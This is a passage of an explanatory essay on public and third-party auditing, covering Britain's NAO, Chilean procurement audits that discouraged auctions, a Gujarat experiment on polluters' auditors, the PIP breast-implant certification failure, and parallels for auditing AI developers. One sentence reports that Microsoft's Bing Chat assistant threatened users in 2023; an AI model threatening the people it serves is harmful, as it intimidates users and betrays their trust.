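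The technical problems make the political one worse. Program objectives are often vague, sometimes because legislators could not agree on anything more definite, so the auditor has no criterion for judging success. Results can take years to appear, and any estimate of how much the program contributed to them will rest on assumptions that an angry department can attack.

Schwartz described several ways audit offices cope. Some avoid the subject of effectiveness altogether. Others practice what he called "tinkering". They use some sophisticated methods but don't ask the most relevant questions, or they play down the failures they find. He counted the NAO among them. Schwartz thought tinkering was dangerous because the auditor enters the political argument anyway, often without the protection of the best social science methods.

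Auditors can also audit the controls that are supposed to produce good results, including the agency's own system for measuring them. In *Public Sector Performance Audit*, the accounting researchers Parker and Jacobs call this a "halfway house" and note that legislators have resorted to it too. Canada's Parliament in effect wrote this approach into law. It protects auditors, who can criticize a department for not knowing whether its program works without having to say whether it does. Parker and Jacobs warn that nobody may then account to the public for the actual outcomes.

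Not all auditors wanted this protection. In a 1990 survey that Lonsdale cites, most of the British public-sector auditors who responded thought their work should include effectiveness, even though this would force them to rely more on personal judgment. They cited as obstacles the lack of measures of final output and the likelihood that departments would accuse them of questioning policy. Other researchers noticed that auditors had little training in economics, and that finding a program ineffective might lead them to recommend spending more, which is awkward for people whose job has been to save money.

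### When checking procedures is the better choice

Even a bold auditor can have good reason to audit procedures. For example, a clinic that stores vaccines has to keep its refrigerator within a set temperature range and log the readings, because most vaccines spoil if they get too warm. An auditor can check this in an afternoon against a criterion that nobody disputes. If the refrigerator has been too warm for a week, the clinic can replace the vaccines before anyone catches measles. An auditor who waited for data on illness would find the problem too late, and might never be able to trace an outbreak to the refrigerator.

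Measuring effects can also take a lot of work. Suppose a training program raises the share of people in work a year later from 50% to 55%, a worthwhile gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need to follow about 1,560 trainees and as many similar people who did not take part. That is hard to do in six months of fieldwork. In the meantime, an auditor can check whether the agency is recording who took part and what happened to them afterwards. If not, the auditor should say so in the first year, because data not collected at the start are often impossible to recover later. On this reading, the Canadian clause is sensible as long as someone eventually analyzes the data.

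The argument for checking the refrigerator relies on existing evidence that temperature matters. It also requires the auditor to check the actual temperature as well as the log, because a nurse can fill in a week of readings in a minute without taking them.

For many programs, auditors have no such evidence to borrow. Good attendance records and qualified instructors do not show that a training course leads to jobs, as GAO made clear in its 1969 report on employment programs. Having a measurement system is not enough either. The agency may prefer to count the people who finish the course, because that number looks better than the number who find work. An auditor can then confirm that the count is accurate without learning whether the course leads to jobs.

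The effort of checking results is also a weaker reason to stop at procedures when a result is easy to observe. Sending 400 test messages to a chatbot, as in the invented example of the self-harm filter, probably takes less time than interviewing the staff about how they manage the filter. An auditor who chooses the interviews anyway needs some other justification.

### Outcomes or controls since 2000

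Even in Australia, one of the pioneers of performance auditing, auditors mostly had not moved toward assessing outcomes by 2012. Parker and Jacobs examined 656 audits by state and territory offices and 101 by the federal office, all from 2001 to 2012, and interviewed 16 senior auditors. Most of the audits assessed controls designed to bring about effective outcomes. A minority assessed the outcomes themselves, mainly in New South Wales, Victoria, Tasmania and the federal office. The researchers chose the federal audits from those that the Auditor General had summarized in annual reports, so the federal sample leans toward audits that the office considered important.

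Official definitions of performance audit differed in the same way. The federal and Northern Territory offices mostly defined it in terms of controls. Queensland and Tasmania did too, but added outcomes toward the end of the period. Even so, earlier researchers had found that some Australian auditors who appeared to limit themselves to controls in fact produced substantial assessments of outcomes.

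Money matters as well as definitions. The share of the federal office's resources that went to performance audit fell from just under 20% in the 1980s to 6% in 1992, and later rose to 50%, according to figures in *How do Supreme Audit Institutions deliver value?*

Britain shows signs of moving in the other direction. In the Durham-led study *Performance Auditing Trends at a Supreme Audit Institution*, Michael, Ferry and colleagues (2025) collected 7,504 NAO performance audits and related documents from 1999 to 2021. They counted 54 keywords grouped under financial, performance, risk management and compliance themes. They conclude that after 2010 the share of financial words rose and the share of performance words fell, while the share of compliance words stayed roughly constant.

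This is weaker evidence than the number of documents suggests. The performance list includes "outcome" and "results", but also "input", "value" and "benefit", which in Britain is the usual word for a welfare payment. The word "results" also counts the same whether auditors measured results or criticised a lack of them. The timing is uncertain as well, because when describing their graphs, the researchers date the decline in performance words to 2014–15 and the steady rise in financial words to 2019–20, both well after 2010.

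Michael and colleagues also report that neither a change of government nor the COVID-19 pandemic made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.15 and p = 0.40). But both tests pooled the four themes, so a rise in financial words could offset a fall in performance words. The tests are therefore weak evidence on whether auditors shifted from one theme to another.

More direct evidence comes from a 2024 history of the NAO by Henry Midgley, also of the Durham team, and others. Drawing on interviews and documents, they argue that the office widened its performance audits after 1988, under Sir John Bourn. Lonsdale's colleagues also remembered Bourn as disliking the examination of "process". According to the history, the NAO became much less interested in outcomes and more interested in how departments were managed after Amyas Morse took over in 2009. At the time, austerity was squeezing the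 budget for performance audits, and the office was also moving money from them to financial audits.

The keyword counts support only part of this account. If auditors had turned to management processes, words such as "process", "control" and "framework" should have become more common, but the compliance list, which includes these words, showed no overall increase in use. Still, if Midgley and colleagues are right, the NAO moved toward outcomes and then away from them under the same 1983 law, with the same bar on questioning policy. The law limited how far auditors could go, and the head of the office and the budget determined how close they came to that limit.

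## Chile: when audit checklists discouraged competitive purchasing

Auditors who check only procedures may learn little about results, and they can also do harm. In Chile, public bodies that were more likely to face a procurement audit later bought less through open auctions, although the government wanted them to hold more. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, traced this shift to the auditors' checklist, which contained far more checks for an auction than for a purchase made without one.

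The Comptroller, Chile's supreme audit institution, conducted the audits. It decided whom to audit and published the final reports. The audited bodies had no say in choosing their auditor, unlike the polluting firms in Gujarat, India, that once chose their own, so a lack of auditor independence does not explain why the audits discouraged competitive purchasing.

### Auctions and direct contracts

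When a Chilean hospital or ministry holds an auction, it publishes its selection criteria on a national online platform, and any qualified firm can bid. For a direct contract, officials pick the supplier, usually after a single quote, and cite one of 21 permitted justifications. In 2011 and 2012, auctions made up 64% of spending on the platform and attracted 13 bidders on average. Direct contracts made up 18%, and most of the rest went through catalogues of centrally negotiated products.

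A direct contract is sometimes the right choice, such as when only one firm makes a spare part, so the rules left purchasing officers some discretion. But before 2011, the government had begun to use new regulations and training to discourage overuse of direct contracts.

The Comptroller told the selected bodies at the start of the year that it would audit them. The auditors then spent about two months examining contracts from earlier years. Gerardino and colleagues studied the purchases the bodies made during the year of the audit, which the audit did not cover.

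### A secret score and its cutoffs

Audit offices deliberately pick large and risky bodies, so a simple comparison of audited and unaudited bodies would mostly reflect differences that existed before the audits. To avoid this problem, the researchers used a scoring system that the Comptroller applied in 2011 and 2012. It gave each body an "importance score" based on factors such as its budget and number of employees. For medium-risk bodies, which were 59% of the total, the Comptroller divided the range of scores into three equal parts. It did this separately for the bodies that each of its internal units monitored. Bodies in a higher part were generally more likely to be audited.

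Two hospitals with almost the same score could therefore fall on different sides of a cutoff. They should differ only in their chance of an audit, so if their purchasing then diverges, the audits are the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It fails if public bodies can adjust their scores to avoid an audit, but these bodies did not know the score existed, and the Comptroller changed the formula every year.

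The main sample had 1,002 observations within ten points of a cutoff, each covering one body in one year. The narrowest comparison used about 480 of them. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an audit by 16 to 19 percentage points, from a base of between 7% and 14%. Many bodies above the cutoff were not audited and some below it were, because the Comptroller also used its own judgment.

### Fewer auctions, fewer bidders, more familiar suppliers

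The researchers estimated each effect in four ways, varying how close to the cutoff a body had to be to be included and how they fitted the trend on either side. The table gives the range of the four estimates. As a rule of thumb, the true effect lies within two standard errors of an estimate 95% of the time.

| Outcome | Just below the cutoff | Change above the cutoff (percentage points) | Standard error |
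|---|---|---|---|
| Spending through auctions | 64–67% | −6.9 to −8.9 | 2.7–3.6 |
| Spending through direct contracts | 11–14% | +6.1 to +7.7 | 2.4–2.8 |
| Spending through auctions with more than three bidders | 32–33% | −5.1 to −8.4 | 3.1–3.6 |
| Chance that the supplier is new to the buyer | 16–17% | −2.4 to −4.6 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Chance that the supplier is a large firm | 30–31% | −4.8 to −7.2 | 1.7–2.3 |
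| Chance that the supplier is from another region | 43–47% | −3.4 to −6.5 | 1.7–3.1 |

The evidence is fairly strong that purchasing shifted from auctions to direct contracts, but the size of the shift is uncertain. The smallest estimate of the drop in auctions, 6.9 points, is consistent with a true drop of about half a point to 13 points. Bodies just above the cutoff had also used direct contracts 2 to 5 points more in the year before the audits. That difference could be due to chance, and the main estimates adjust for it, but it is large enough to matter when the estimated effect is 6 to 8 points.

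These figures measure the effect of crossing the cutoff, which is smaller than the effect of an audit because crossing it made an audit only somewhat more likely. Dividing them by the increase in the likelihood of an audit implies that an audit cut the auction share by 38 to 49 points, which seems implausibly large. Gerardino and colleagues warn against relying on this estimate because the increase in audits at the cutoff is statistically too weak to support the calculation.

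Among the supplier results, the drop in large firms holds in all four versions, but the regional result is weaker. It excludes buyers in the capital region, where most suppliers are local anyway, and loses statistical significance when those buyers are included.

More than half of the increase in direct contracts came from purchases that officials justified as emergencies, which rose by 4 to 5 percentage points from about 1% of spending. Real emergencies would probably not cluster just above a secret cutoff. Auditors find it difficult to disprove this justification afterwards, and officials can turn almost any purchase into an emergency by waiting long enough.

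It is less certain whether the public got worse value. Other economists have found that giving officials more discretion can improve cost and quality, particularly in capable governments such as Chile's. The researchers found price increases of 10% to 15%, but they could compare prices only for goods sold in clear units such as kilograms or liters, which made up 2.2% of spending. They then narrowed the comparison to the products whose purchasing method had shifted most. The price result is suggestive, and it may not apply to services.

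### Fifty-one checks against nineteen

The shift surprised the Comptroller's leaders, who had assumed that audits would, if anything, encourage auctions. They could not explain it from their records, because auditors wrote down the infractions they found but not the checks they made. So in 2015 the Comptroller ran additional audits of 105 contracts at 18 randomly selected bodies, using the same checklist but recording every check. The researchers wrote in a summary for the Cato Institute that the field auditors did not know why they were collecting the extra data.

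A direct contract went through 19 checks on average and a comparable auction through about 51. Auditors found 1.8 infractions per direct contract and about 4.5 per auction, after adjusting for the size of the purchase and the type of product. Both rates are roughly 9 infractions per 100 checks, so officials who ran auctions were no more careless but had more steps to get wrong. About 90% of the extra checks concerned how officials awarded the contract, which is where the two methods differ.

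Gerardino and colleagues reprint the checklist, which has 95 items. For an auction, auditors check whether the call for bids gives the full name and email address of the officer in charge, and whether the evaluation committee signed the bid-opening report. Unlike the temperature of a vaccine refrigerator, the officer's email address has no known link to a good result. For a direct contract above a small threshold, they check that officials gave reasons for not holding an auction and got three quotes where the rules require them. Auditors also check that the goods arrived and that services were adequate, but no item compares the price with what other buyers paid.

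Some of the findings were serious. The most common serious infraction in awarding contracts was choosing a bid that was not the best under the published criteria, and the most common minor one was missing the deadline for opening bids. An official who buys without an auction cannot commit either infraction. Auditors marked 24% of auctions and 12% of direct contracts for a formal investigation, although with so few contracts this difference could be due to chance.

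Findings also hurt the officials responsible. In 2021, 213 purchasing officers answered a survey (27% of those asked). Fewer than one in five thought dismissal, demotion or criminal penalties were very likely after a finding, but about two-thirds expected a reprimand, and 73% rated the overall consequences as at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary.

The evidence counts against two other explanations that the researchers considered. Officers probably did not hold fewer auctions because they expected less auditing the following year, since the chance of another audit did not fall and only 4% of them believed that it did. A lack of time after audits is also an unlikely reason, because officers spent a median of only five hours on an auction. The checklist is the best explanation available, but it is inferred from two separate findings. Nobody observed officers learning about the checks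 and then changing their minds about an auction.

By the second year the effect had shrunk by about half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Officials at the audited bodies may have returned to auctions, or bodies that were not audited at first may have begun to avoid auctions too, which would also narrow the gap between the two groups. This second change could have happened because many bodies just below the cutoff had an audit the following year, and 80% of the surveyed officers learn about audits from colleagues elsewhere.

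### How a better purchase produces more findings

To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose an auction involves 20 checks and a direct contract involves 9, and each check has a 10% chance of finding an infraction. On average, the auditor will report 2.0 findings on the auction (20 × 0.10) and 0.9 on the direct contract (9 × 0.10). The chance of a clean report is 12% for the auction and 39% for the direct contract.

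Suppose the auction gets the same equipment for $100,000 that would cost $110,000 by direct contract. The auction is the better purchase, but the official who ran it has more than twice as many findings to explain. To get down to the direct contract's 0.9 findings, that official would have to cut the error rate from 10% to 4.5% per step, and it's much easier to call the purchase urgent and use a direct contract.

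If the auditor reports findings per check, both purchases score 0.10, and the penalty for holding an auction disappears as long as superiors respond to the rate and not to the number of findings. But the rate counts a missing email address the same as a contract awarded to the wrong firm.

If auditors compared prices and quality, the incentive would reverse, because the official who used the direct contract would have to explain a $10,000 overpayment. But auditors need a reliable benchmark for this, and even the researchers could compare prices for only a small fraction of Chile's spending.

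Auditors can also equalize the expected number of findings for auctions and direct contracts without measuring results. They could check a random 9 of the auction's 20 steps, which lowers the expected findings to 0.9 but leaves an average of 1.1 infractions per auction undiscovered. Or they could audit direct contracts more often. If they examine 10% of auctions and 22% of direct contracts, each purchase carries an expected 0.2 findings. After seeing the study's results, the Comptroller shifted more audit attention to direct contracting. Gerardino and colleagues also suggest examining in more depth whether the reason for avoiding an auction was valid, which would address the false emergencies most directly.

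### Rewarding what is measured

Long before the Chilean audits, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presented a general model of this kind of problem. In the model, an employee divides limited attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time on the tested skills and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching writing. A bigger bonus makes this worse because it shifts more of their attention to the test.

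The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be. In some cases a fixed salary is best, even if the test scores are perfectly accurate.

Auditors in Chile checked whether officials had followed the required steps, but not whether the purchase was a good one. The case doesn't fit the model exactly, because teachers in the model move toward the measured work, while Chilean officials moved away from auctions, the procedure auditors checked most closely. They did so because auditors counted mistakes and gave no credit for attracting more bidders. The model's practical advice still applies, however, and suggests that superiors should be more lenient about minor errors in auctions until auditors can judge value for money.

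### The penalty for keeping more records

AI developers also decide how much to document. Suppose one developer documents 20 safety tests and a rival documents 9. If each record has a 10% chance of containing a defect, such as a missing approval or an unexplained change of method, an auditor who checks whatever is on file will report an average of 2 findings against the first developer and 0.9 against the second. The more thorough company looks worse, and its managers may decide to document less or run fewer tests.

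Nobody appears to have measured whether audits have this effect on AI developers, but there is evidence of similar behavior in related settings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes how companies bury the findings of investigations into cyber incidents because a written account could serve as evidence of negligence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023, and argue that publishing one was not in its public-relations interest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that developers may worry about outside assessors uncovering improprieties that create legal or reputational risk.

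Records can also protect a company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that developers may reduce their liability if they can show that they follow best practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that developers may invest in safeguards earlier if they expect an independent review. Both are predictions, so the net effect on AI developers is unknown.

The Chilean estimates cannot fill that gap. They come from mid-sized public bodies of medium risk, where individual officers feared for their careers and could choose between two well-defined procedures. An AI company has to consider its lawyers and investors, and may be able to negotiate what the auditor sees. Its decision not to run a test is also less visible because it leaves no record, unlike a direct contract, which is recorded on the platform.

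Audit criteria that list the required tests would remove the advantage of keeping fewer records. If the list has 20 tests and the auditor counts each missing one as a finding, the rival with 9 records gets 11 findings for missing tests and 0.9 for defects, or 11.9 in all, against 2.0 for the thorough developer. Chile's auditors could not count a missing auction as a finding, because the law allowed direct contracts with a justification. A drawback of such a list is that developers would have little reason to run tests that are not on it, including tests for dangers nobody had thought of when it was written. An auditor who tests both companies' models directly can compare them without relying on what either company chose to record.

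## Gujarat: what happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists this as one of the two most cited definitions. Suppose an auditor finds 90% of violations but reports only a third of those, so readers learn of 30%. Training the auditor to find every violation would raise this only to 33%, but getting the auditor to report everything already found would raise it to 90%.

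Auditor independence mainly affects reporting. If the auditee can replace the auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep quiet about violations. GAO doesn't have this problem, because the agencies it audits cannot dismiss it. Polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat could dismiss their auditors. In 2009, four economists and the state's pollution regulator began a two-year experiment to test what would happen if the plants couldn't.

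### Reports that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's audits began after farmers sued the state in 1995 for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court ordered polluting plants to have outside audits. This history comes from *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the experiment.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system worked. Each plant hired and paid a certified audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons of the year, sample the waste water and boiler smoke, and send the results to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and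 could lose their certificate for false reports. Even so, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the results were unreliable.

Many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported, since audits often sold for less than the measurements would have cost. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time), and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Visiting a typical textile plant three times and having a laboratory analyze the samples cost about 40,000 rupees. An auditor who has agreed on the result in advance has no reason to measure anything, so the lack of independence in Gujarat affected whether auditors measured pollution as well as what they reported.

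To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had engineers repeat some of the measurements. The legal limit for suspended particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. In the auditors' reports, 73% of readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

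Readings that cluster just below a limit do not prove fraud on their own, but only the auditors' readings clustered there. The engineers' readings would have too if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet. Some plants may have cleaned up for the auditor's visit, since they knew when the auditor was coming but not when the engineers were. That could account for part of the gap, but it hardly explains why so many of the auditors' readings landed just under the limit. The engineers even found more very clean plants than the auditors did, perhaps because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a safe number than to document a very low one.

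### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A reputation for leniency no longer brought an auditor more work.
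- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. The money came from funds raised for the study, not from the plants.
- Engineering colleges made back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

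A 20% chance of a back-check is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If the engineers pick plants independently, they have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of visiting at least one of ten plants where an auditor invented readings.

### More honest reports, and somewhat cleaner water

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also measured pollution at a sample of plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare false reporting in the two groups. They measured emissions at both groups about six months after the last audits. The table gives the main results, with standard errors in brackets.

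| | All pollutants | Water | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports of compliance, old rules (percentage points) | 28.8 (2.3) | 27.3 (3.3) | 31.1 (3.2) |
| Change under the new rules (percentage points) | −23.4 (3.9) | −16.6 (5.0) | −34.5 (5.6) |
| Change in emissions (standard deviations) | −0.211 (0.099) | −0.300 (0.159) | −0.053 (0.057) |
| Change in readings within the limit (percentage points) | +2.7 (2.7) | +3.9 (3.9) | +0.2 (2.8) |

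The first row shows how much more often the auditors reported a reading within the limit than the engineers did. Under the old rules, the engineers found 55.7% of readings within the limit, and the auditors' figure was 28.8 percentage points higher. The new rules cut this gap by 23.4 points, or 81%, to about 5 points.

If the new rules cut false reports by about 80%, such reports were about five times as common under the old rules. Summaries of the study often misstate this. Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a digest for managers, describes audits as only 80% more likely to be falsely favorable when the factory chose and paid the auditor.

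About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to submit one. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of plants that did submit, the reduction shrank from 23.4 to 19 points, which is still large. False reporting continued under the new rules. For particles in smoke, 39% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

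The evidence on emissions is weaker. The average fall of 0.211 standard deviations is statistically significant, but it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.114. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also high. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The change in air pollution is indistinguishable from zero, even though the auditors' reports on air had improved the most. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives a 28% cut in emissions of air and water pollutants, a figure that does not appear in the paper.

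The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Plants can pollute much less and still break the law if they start far above the limit. For example, at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, one common measure of organic waste averaged 191 milligrams per liter, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.211 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per liter, which would leave the average plant at almost five times the limit.

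The dirtiest plants appear to have made most of the cuts in pollution, and they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest reports would probably have changed much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

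### Which part did the work?

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package of reforms, because Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much each part contributed. The 81% figure also comes from the last season of the second year, when auditors' pay already depended on accuracy, so it can't be credited to random assignment of auditors alone.

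Auditors reported higher pollution under the new rules from the first season, a year before accuracy affected their pay, so the other parts of the reform must have had some effect without the bonus. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by a further 0.257 standard deviations relative to the trend, which suggests that the bonus helped too, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that the back-checks helped. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old rules became more accurate at other plants under those rules, presumably because they realized that engineers might turn up there as well.

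The same audit firm was stricter or more lenient depending on who had chosen it, who paid it and whether anyone might check its work, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Over the two years, firms that did so were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when they worked under the new rules.

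Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some back-checks. If the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, a randomly assigned auditor still could not do it properly. And without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe from the plant. The reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

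### What Gujarat adopted

The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but the High Court did not give the required permission until 2015. According to J-PAL, new software then began assigning auditors at random across the state, and plants paid a fixed price. The new guidelines also called for double-checking the auditors' work, according to 3ie, but in 2019 officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and nobody was repeating the measurements on site. 3ie could not get an explanation from the officials, but suggests a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Gujarat had left out the check that would show whether the rest of the reform was working, and the results of the experiment may not carry over to the system it adopted.

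Later evidence is thin. In a 2022 audit of air pollution control in Gujarat, India's supreme audit institution, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined 26 audit reports from 2017–18 and 2018–19. In the chapter *Other important issues*, CAG reported mismatches between the auditors' air samples and data from the regulator's inspections and continuous monitors. It also criticized the regulator for keeping the reports from the public. Only six reports estimated the total pollution a plant released, and five of those estimates were wrong. The state government replied that the legal limits apply to concentrations, not total quantities.

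These findings are worrying, but they don't show that the reform failed. The 26 plants included refineries and power stations, whereas the experiment covered smaller plants, and the CAG did not compare the 26 with plants under the old rules. The regulator's capacity to act on reports is a separate concern. Between 2008 and 2020, the number of permits it had granted rose from about 21,000 to 73,500, and in 2018 the state cut the regulator's authorized posts from 728 to 505.

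Other states showed interest but did not follow. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) planned in a circular to choose auditors at random and pay them itself, using fees from the plants. Medium-risk plants that submitted such an audit would be exempt from routine inspection, removing one chance to catch a false report. 3ie found that Odisha had not changed its system as of 2019.

National rules followed in August 2025. They require random assignment of auditors but leave fees to later guidelines (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). They also list audits assigned by the "project proponent" (the company under audit) among an auditor's tasks, without explaining how this fits with random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules bar financial ties between auditors and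 companies but do not address the conflict of having the company pay for the audit. A former head of one state's regulator told the outlet that authorities would still have to act on what auditors found. Nearly half the posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant.

### Who pays for factory audits, and who conducts them

Evidence from other industries also suggests that payment matters, though the measured effect is much smaller. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing company conducted between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked whether suppliers of goods such as clothes, toys and electronics followed their customers' rules on issues including child labor, working hours and safety. The study compared audits of the same factory over time, so fixed differences between factories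 cannot explain the results.

Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the customer did, a difference of about 0.6 violations against an average of 6.5. The effect may be smaller than in Gujarat because the customers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid probably had less freedom to choose a lenient auditor. The two studies also measured different things. Nobody repeated the audits in the factory study, so we can't tell how many violations the auditors missed, whoever paid.

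The number of violations recorded also varied with who was on the audit team. Each additional training course taken by the team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more recorded violations, or about one more for every seven courses. A graduate degree made no detectable difference. Teams recorded 4% fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before, perhaps because that auditor looked for the same problems again or had grown friendly with the managers. Teams with at least one woman recorded roughly 6% more violations than all-male teams.

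In DeAngelo's terms, training probably helps auditors discover violations, while payment affects whether they report them. In the factory study, Short and colleagues counted only violations that auditors had both found and recorded, so they could not separate the two effects. The study was also observational, because although interviewees told them that a supplier's record did not determine who paid, they could not assign payment at random. A longer list of violations is also not always more accurate, since a strict auditor may record trivial faults that a more experienced one would sensibly ignore.

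### A measurement someone else can repeat

The Gujarat reform relied on a second person being able to measure the same pollutant again. The engineers used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, and half of their visits to plants under the new rules came within ten days of the audit. Emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, and the researchers judged each auditor on the average difference across nine measures of pollution. Averaging reduces the effect of chance variation and makes a habit of reporting low numbers easier to see.

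Auditors in Gujarat also described each plant's condition and recommended improvements, but their bonus did not depend on this work. An engineer who visited ten days later might have disagreed with the recommendations without being able to show that the auditor had been dishonest. At the invented chatbot company, a second tester could send the filter another 400 messages and compare the miss rates, as long as the company had not changed the filter since the first test. If the first auditor had instead interviewed managers and concluded that they took safety seriously, a second auditor could interview them again and reach a different conclusion, but this would not show which auditor was right.

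## Quality-system certificates, from breast implants to AI

The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker, in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. From late 2002, PIP was filling implants with silicone not approved for that use. TÜV's auditors checked how PIP organized its production but did not test the implants. A laboratory can readily analyze the gel, but European law did not generally require the auditors to have it tested.

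AI developers can now buy a similar certificate for the way they manage their AI systems.

### What TÜV had to inspect, and what it inspected

To sell breast implants in the European Union, a manufacturer had to put the CE mark on them, which declares that a product meets EU rules. It also needed approval from a notified body, an organization designated by a member state to check manufacturers. The manufacturer could choose its notified body, and PIP chose TÜV.

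*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2017) sets out the three tasks that the procedure gave TÜV. TÜV had to audit PIP's quality system, meaning its written policies and procedures for design, manufacture and final inspection, and visit its factory as part of the audit. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also had to examine a dossier on the implant's design, which named a gel made by the company NuSil. Finally, it had to inspect PIP periodically to make sure that the company was applying the approved system. The law allowed, but did not expressly require, TÜV to arrive unannounced and to carry out or request tests.

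According to the EU court, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected business records or had the implants examined. TÜV later told French judges that it had carried out 13 audits, one every 11.5 months on average. The French courts found that the auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, which seems to conflict with the EU court's account. The EU court took its facts from a German case, while the French judges could draw on a criminal investigation.

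### The gel that PIP did not buy

The French medical-products regulator discovered the fraud when it inspected PIP on March 16 and 17, 2010, and found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the dossier. The unapproved gel could cause inflammation, and the implants could rupture early. PIP was in liquidation within two weeks. The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, and French courts later convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

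PIP's purchasing records contained the evidence. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, recounts in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) that PIP's purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002 and that it bought none in 2004. That year it made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the database but did not invent NuSil purchases to replace them.

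An auditor could have found the gap with simple arithmetic. At an assumed 300 grams of gel per implant, 20,000 implants need about 6 tonnes, and PIP had bought none. TÜV objected that the comparison was much harder in practice. Auditors would have had to pick out one gel among the many materials PIP bought, including seven other NuSil silicones, separate the relevant implants from PIP's other products, and allow for existing stock and canceled orders. TÜV argued that this made sense only if they already had some reason for suspicion. The objection has some merit for a small shortfall, but a year without any purchases is easy to notice, and after two years of falling purchases PIP would have had to explain where 6 tonnes of stock came from.

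Announcing the visits also helped PIP. Its employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so the French judges concluded that a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud. The judges added that TÜV could have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

Data on patient outcomes would have come too late. TÜV cited official French figures showing that about 0.04% of PIP's silicone implants ruptured between 2002 and 2007, in line with other makers, and that the rate rose only at the end of 2009. As with the vaccine refrigerator, it was better to check early and directly, in this case by checking the gel itself as well as PIP's procedure for ordering it.

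### A duty to act on evidence

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim, and Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU court what the law had required of TÜV.

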